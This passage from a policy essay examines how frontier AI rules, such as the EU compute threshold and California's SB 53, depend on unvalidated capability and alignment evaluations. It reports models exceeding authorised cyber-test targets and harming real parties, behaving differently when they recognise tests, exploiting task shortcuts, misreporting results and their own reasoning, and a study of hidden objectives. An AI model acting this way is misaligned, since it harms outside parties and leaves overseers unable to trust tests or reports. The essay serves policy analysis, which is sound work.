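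Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials can judge by "indicators and benchmarks" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The law uses compute as a proxy for these capabilities and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. The Commission's published answers about the rules say the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, which a handful of companies made at the time.

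Compute was a reasonable proxy when negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. More compute had reliably produced more capable models, and outside estimates put only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, above the threshold. Compute has since become a worse proxy.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued in the three years since the negotiators' agreement, a company could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using about a twentieth of the compute. The estimate is rough, and their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives anything from a sixth to less than a hundredth.

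The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. A month later it released R1, a version with further training that matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests. The threshold also covers more models than it used to. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it, many of them well behind the leading models.

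Compute used after training also matters more than it did. Companies now let models work through a problem at length before answering, which can raise their scores a great deal. The threshold doesn't count this compute.

The figure, like the 56-bit key, was fixed while the cost of reaching the same result kept falling. The Commission can change it without reopening the whole Act, but it isn't obvious which way to move it. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the number should rise as leading developers train larger ones. It should fall if the aim is to cover models that could help someone build a weapon, because training a model with that ability costs less every year and the ability doesn't become less dangerous when a better model comes out. The Commission's definition is relative to the state of the art, though it allows for society adapting to more advanced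 models.

The best defence of the threshold is that it only decides which companies must examine their models more closely. A company with a harmless model above the threshold loses some time on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious mistake, and to find one, officials need a way to measure what models can do.

### What a capability evaluation involves

A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something, usually something dangerous. Evaluators generally work in four steps:

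1. They choose an ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and write tasks that require it.
2. They connect the model to a "harness", the software that passes it each task and lets it use tools and keep notes. They often switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, since a refusal would hide the ability.
3. They run each task many times and grade the results.
4. They compare the results with a level that they or the company chose beforehand.

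The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A typical cyber task is "capture the flag", in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

A failed evaluation does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because a better harness might bring it out. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9 and 62.7 percent, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The software company MindStudio explains that products often preserve a model's reasoning between steps, so testing a model in the same way arguably reflects real use. It adds that OpenAI compared its adapted score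 with scores that older models had earned under less favourable conditions.

The newer model appears almost eight points better than the older one with the standard harness, but no real improvement shows up with the adapted one. A law that restricted any model scoring above 80 percent would restrict both models or neither, depending on the harness. Serum laboratories had the same trouble with their guinea pig and glassware tests, but they could check both tests against a standard serum. AI evaluators have no equivalent standard.

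### How far the tests are validated

A validated measure has to give consistent results across laboratories and track what it is meant to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. Only 16 percent of the studies used a statistical test to compare models, so many reported differences could have been due to chance. Most of these were academic benchmarks, not government tests of dangerous abilities, but Article 51 lets officials classify a model by benchmarks without specifying which ones are good enough.

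Epoch AI has checked benchmarks against real work. Its index combines many tests into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Despite the near tie, Astra led on math, while Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then gave both models some of the group's own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. Each model met 65 percent of the requirements on average, which counted as failing. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models under study.

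In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. The index had ranked the leaders correctly in October, but in November it put the top two nearly level even though GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

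These tasks come from one small organisation, whose own staff judged the answers, so another employer might find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. But Hong and colleagues attribute the mismatch to general causes, namely that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train their models for the test. A legal threshold would give companies another reason to train for the test, or to train their models to score badly.

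Researchers have done less work on whether different laboratories get the same results. Government institutes from several countries have run joint tests since 2024, partly to find out how much small differences in method change the results. This work is closer to the early stages of validating a toxicity test than to a finished validation.

### What researchers can explain inside a model

Engineers know exactly how they train a model. It starts as a network of random numbers, called weights. A program repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later training rewards good answers and successful work. The engineers can read every weight in the finished model, but reading a trillion numbers doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

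Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. This is hard partly because each unit in the network is involved in many unrelated ideas. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to separate the activity inside one of Anthropic's Claude models into as many as 34 million "features". Many of these matched ideas that people recognise. When the researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly everything it wrote.

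*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how features in a model activate one another. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and it answered "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of mechanism because the researchers correctly predicted the effect of the swap.

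Researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn at school. A model's account of its methods can therefore be wrong, which matters for any rule that relies on models' written reasoning.

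The method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and understanding how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Frontier models now work on single tasks for hours and write many thousands of words. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on features of this kind after finding that a much simpler method spotted harmful requests better.

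By November 2026 companies were using such tools in their safety checks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each test conversation, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found strong signs of this in 43 percent of the conversations, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone reading only the model's words would miss some of these cases. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

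Researchers can explain some of a model's answers and detect some of its internal states, but they cannot work out from its weights what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. The people who wrote the rules knew still less, since California's legislators passed SB 53 only six months after the work on Dallas and Texas appeared.

Regulators knew more about the harms. They understood how stolen passwords and ransomware hurt a hospital long before a language model could write a phishing email or a computer virus. Parson's point about familiar chemicals in new factories applies to much AI misuse, but not to a model that acts against its operators' wishes, which has few precedents.

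### Cyber skills are the easiest to measure

Cyber skills are the best measured of the risks on the Commission's list because the tests measure the dangerous act itself. Two graders will agree on whether a model retrieved the protected data. Singer and colleagues also note that, outside the tests, models have already exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

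The measures still have gaps. A simulated network may have no one defending it, so success there doesn't show that an attack would work on a well-run bank. Tests can also become too easy. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so the test can't show whether a later model is more dangerous.

Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to measure. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

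AISI, one of the best-equipped government testers, paused its riskiest and most important cyber evaluations for weeks while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The biologists who tested cloned polyoma DNA in the 1970s also had to contain an experiment before they knew how dangerous it was.

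Biological risks are harder to measure, because nobody can ethically test the final step. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had small groups of people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those by people with only the internet. But the graders scored only written plans, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out a good one. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

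### A model's aims are the hardest

The worst-measured risk is that a model will pursue something its developers and users don't want. Loss of control is on the Commission's list, and SB 53 covers models that evade their developers' control. Tests can measure this risk only if a model behaves the same way in them as it does when the consequences are real.

Models often recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones.

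A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result, and there is little evidence on whether it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same change made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a regulator who tested the newer model openly could see about a fifth as much cheating as users would.

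Good test results are hard to interpret. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the difference. Even if recognition played no part, no failures in 300 runs would show only that the true rate was probably below one in 100, by the same 3/n bound that limited what aviation engineers could learn from tests. An agent used a million times a day could still go beyond its target thousands of times a day.

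AISI and Anthropic had the same difficulty when they investigated the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. In the OECD's terms, their result was fairly reliable, but they could not agree on its relevance.

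The model's written reasoning did not settle the matter either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident at AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because otherwise an invalid excuse would be enough to dismiss the behaviour.

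The closest thing to a validation study for tests of a model's aims is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not see its weights or training data, did not. This resembles the way toxicologists check a test on coded chemicals, and it suggests that a regulator who can only send questions to a model is at a serious disadvantage. But the teams knew that the model had some hidden problem, and the researchers knew what it was. When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody has a known answer to check that result against.

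## What the history implies for AI rules

Scientists have not validated any test of what a frontier model will tend to do, and they have only partly validated the tests of what it can do. People disagree about whether this is a reason to delay binding rules or to write them quickly, and the history of older technologies gives some support to both views.

### The argument for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Casper and colleagues quote him alongside Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who gave similar reasons that year for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53. A version of the argument based on history would go like this:

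1. Rules written before regulators have a validated measure do not last.
2. Frontier AI has no validated measure of its main dangers.
3. A rule that does not last costs more than it gives.
4. So governments should wait for the measures.

The comparison of twelve older rules only partly supports the claim that rules without a measure don't last. Those rules survived about as often as the others, but regulators reopened them sooner, after a median of 5.5 years instead of 25. Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that a statute's staying in force doesn't help companies much if its requirements keep changing, because they have to comply with the current version. But the early changes to the NIH Guidelines and DO-178 were improvements.

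The lack of validated measures for frontier AI is a reason to delay rules only if the measures will be developed without them. That sometimes happens, as with Ehrlich's antitoxin unit, but drug companies ran few good controlled trials until the 1962 law required them. The strongest argument for waiting is that AI companies already test their models voluntarily, but they also choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sent threats to some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

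Whether a short-lived rule is worth having depends on what it requires. Suppose a reporting rule costs companies $30 million a year and lasts three years. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster in that time by at least 0.9 percentage points. A rule that kept new models off the market might cost a hundred times as much, and would have to lower the chance by 90 points. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the change in risk, but the example shows why the case for waiting is much stronger for bans than for reporting rules.

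Short-lived rules can also do lasting damage. For example, American export limits left weak encryption on web servers until 2015. But those limits dictated the design of the product, and a duty to report incidents does not.

### The argument for acting early

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt "process" rules, which govern how developers work, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. They also argue that if governments simply wait, the evidence they get will be skewed, because companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the research depends on industry money.

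Their list of 15 measures includes registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also want courts to be able to compare a company's safety records with its competitors'. Companies have lost lawsuits because their own documents showed they knew of a danger, so lawyers advise staff to be careful about what they write down. If records were compulsory, companies could no longer protect themselves by leaving dangers unrecorded.

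The main historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, gives more detail on both. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial, linked smoking to lung cancer. A 1954 study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm.

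The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on the packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this over stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and the federal rule overrode stricter state rules. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their documents. Under a 1998 settlement, they had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

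The oil industry had good forecasts early too. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute said that carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25 percent by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. In public, the industry kept stressing uncertainty.

Both cases show that an industry can use calls for more evidence to delay rules. They are weaker evidence that early rules create knowledge, because the knowledge already existed. By the mid-1950s doctors had a good measure of the harm from smoking, but Congress did nothing for a decade. A disclosure law might have brought out the companies' research much sooner, but Congress never tried one. The people calling for delay were also wrong in both cases, whereas many biologists who doubted that recombinant DNA was dangerous turned out to be right about K-12.

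The four older rules that had no measure provide a better test. Only the NIH Guidelines led people to develop one, and they imposed burdensome limits that biologists could get lifted by producing evidence. Casper and colleagues defend process rules partly because they impose little burden, but such rules also give people little reason to run difficult experiments. They are probably better at getting companies to disclose what they already know.

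Even disclosure rules can fail. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias, but lets them decide whether they are covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying had weakened California's SB 53 and that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions. Acting early may therefore produce a law without the parts that would make disclosure effective.

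### Positions in between

Bommasani and colleagues want policy to rest on evidence, in which they include simulations, forecasts and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened. They ask lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine. Their practical proposals overlap heavily with the list from Casper and colleagues. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, added provisions based on them in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The two groups still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model, and neither gives a figure.

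Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized a draft of the California report in March 2025. The draft said governments had missed an early chance to secure the internet, citing among other examples the Morris worm, a program that got out of control in 1988 and infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines. Mueller replied that the internet protocol did not yet exist in 1975, so regulators could not have known what to secure. He thinks nobody can anticipate a technology's effects more than three or four years ahead. He wants governments to regulate particular uses, such as flight control, rather than AI models.

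Mueller is right about the history, but his argument is much stronger against designing safeguards for a distant future than against reporting duties. He also saw no evidence that frontier models had changed hacking much, but 16 months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Rules on uses have not been easier to write than rules on models. The European Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk uses in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an explainer updated in October 2026. The rules on models started on time, with a code of practice in place of standards.

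### An FDA for AI

In 2023 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for an agency like the FDA to review AI before large-scale release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what that would take. They define approval as a process in which a regulator requires tests and can veto the product based on the results. The two powers strengthen each other, since companies test more when they need good results to sell the product.

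Several conditions that make this work for drugs may not hold for AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but people can modify a model after release or connect it to better tools, so officials would have to decide when it had become a new product. A company can keep a failed drug off the market, but a thief could copy and use an unreleased model. Toxicologists know most of the ways a drug can cause harm and can estimate how often each occurs from thousands of patients. There is no agreed list of possible AI disasters, and no sample of past cases from which to estimate how often they would happen. Officials can usually tell when a company is running a drug trial, but AI companies can train and test models in private. Data-centre operators may notice a very large training run.

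Even for drugs, enforcement is patchy. When the FDA approved new drugs in 2008, the companies promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26 of them.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, as American drug regulators did between 1906 and 1962. They admit that this approach fails if the worst harm comes early and nobody can undo it.

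The 1938 drug law suggests that approval can work with limited measurement. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, blocked thalidomide without any test for birth defects, but she could say what evidence she wanted. A reviewer of AI models who couldn't do that would end up refusing everything or approving models on trust.

### Governing by inquiry

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco doubt that better tests will be enough. A measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, as when schools teach to the test. They think the problem is worse with AI, because scores can feed directly into training without anyone having to work out how to game them. They want oversight to rely on continual learning and inquiry.

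A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on is overstated. Developers change the weights later by training on similar tasks, which gives regulators some chance to keep their tests secret. Regulators also have to end their inquiry at some point, because a company needs to know whether it may release its model.

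### How AI differs from the older technologies

AI is changing faster. The NIH took two and a half years to rewrite its Guidelines. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall about 13-fold in that time at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. This is a stronger argument against putting fixed numbers in rules than against having rules at all.

Like AI, some other technologies have many uses. Encryption protects both bank transfers and criminals' messages, and gene cloning has thousands of applications. But regulators in those fields could name one main danger, whereas tests of AI cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

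AI companies know far more about their products than officials do, much as IBM and the NSA knew more about DES than outsiders did in 1977. Officials can more easily check how much compute was used to train a model than find out what the model does inside the company before release.

AI is most unusual in that a model can behave differently when tested, while a serum's strength does not depend on whether it is being tested. The nearest precedent is the diesel scandal of 2015, when investigators found that Volkswagen had programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the excess emissions by measuring them on the road, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. AI regulators could similarly sample what models do in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cheating deliberately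 and investigators could find it in the code, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably detect this from its weights.

### What AI rules could borrow

| Design choice | A case to copy | A case to avoid | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | American limits on particles in the air, with a legal duty to review the science | DES, renewed in 1993 despite published designs for breaking it | One body reviews the evidence every two years and another decides |
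| Duty to report | Investigation of every civil air accident | Drug reports that relied on busy doctors | Independent investigators receive reports of incidents and near misses |
| Process rules | NIH Guidelines, which evidence could relax | DO-178, where proving a step useless saves a company little | A company may drop a step after publishing evidence that it does nothing |
| Numerical limits that expire | NIST's advice to stop relying on 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013 | HIPAA's threshold of 20,000 people, unchanged since 2000 | The compute threshold lapses unless officials renew it and give reasons |
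| Public testing laboratory | The official antitoxin unit of 1905 | The 1955 polio vaccine tests, which missed live virus | A laboratory keeps reference models with known abilities and flaws |

Who receives safety reports matters. American pilots, for example, can report problems confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow list of AI incidents that developers must report and users may report, because loose criteria bring in so many reports that the important ones are missed.

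AI rules that applied the lessons of this history would use training compute, if at all, as a simple first filter, because test results are available only after training and user numbers only later. They would let officials replace the metric as well as change the threshold. If the EU's threshold lapsed, officials could still designate models individually based on their capabilities.

A public laboratory could supply a frozen reference model for AI tests, much as Ehrlich supplied a standard serum for measuring antitoxin. Every evaluator would run it alongside the new model, so that a difference in their equipment would show up in both results. This would not remove every discrepancy, because some testing software suits one model better than another. The laboratory could also plant hidden flaws in models, send them to auditors, and record how often the auditors found the flaws.

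### How soon will governments rewrite today's rules?

"Major revision" means the same here as in the comparison of the twelve older rules. The table shows how many of those rules had undergone a major revision by a given age. The forecast applies separately to the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and to SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| Age of the rule | Revised, all twelve older rules | Revised, the four without a measure | Forecast for each AI rule |
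|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 30–50% |
| 10 years | 5 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 65–85% |
| 25 years | 7 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 80–95% |

The chance of a major revision passes 50 percent after four or five years, between about late 2029 and early 2031. The ten-year forecast gives more weight to the four rules without a measure because AI rules have been short-lived so far. President Biden's reporting order lasted 15 months, and the EU amended its AI Act within two years. The forecast is not higher because much of the detail is in the EU's code of practice and the companies' own frameworks, which can change while the laws stay the same.

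The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses, so it does not count as a major revision of the rules on models. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, calls it the first major revision of how the Act is implemented, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In September 2026, California set standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). If new duties counted as a revision, California's rules would have lasted less than a year before being revised.

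The range is wide mostly because there are so few cases. Among the four rules without a measure, the NIH Guidelines went 2.5 years before a major revision and the Privacy Act has gone almost 52 without one. All the others changed within eight years.

Politics could also move the date by years in either direction. President Trump has already issued an order seeking to override state AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing the same elements, so one federal statute could replace all three, much as the federal cigarette label overrode state rules in 1966. A disaster could bring stricter rules within months. Without political intervention or a disaster, the most likely occasion for a revision in Europe is the full evaluation of the AI Act, which the Commission must deliver by August 2029.
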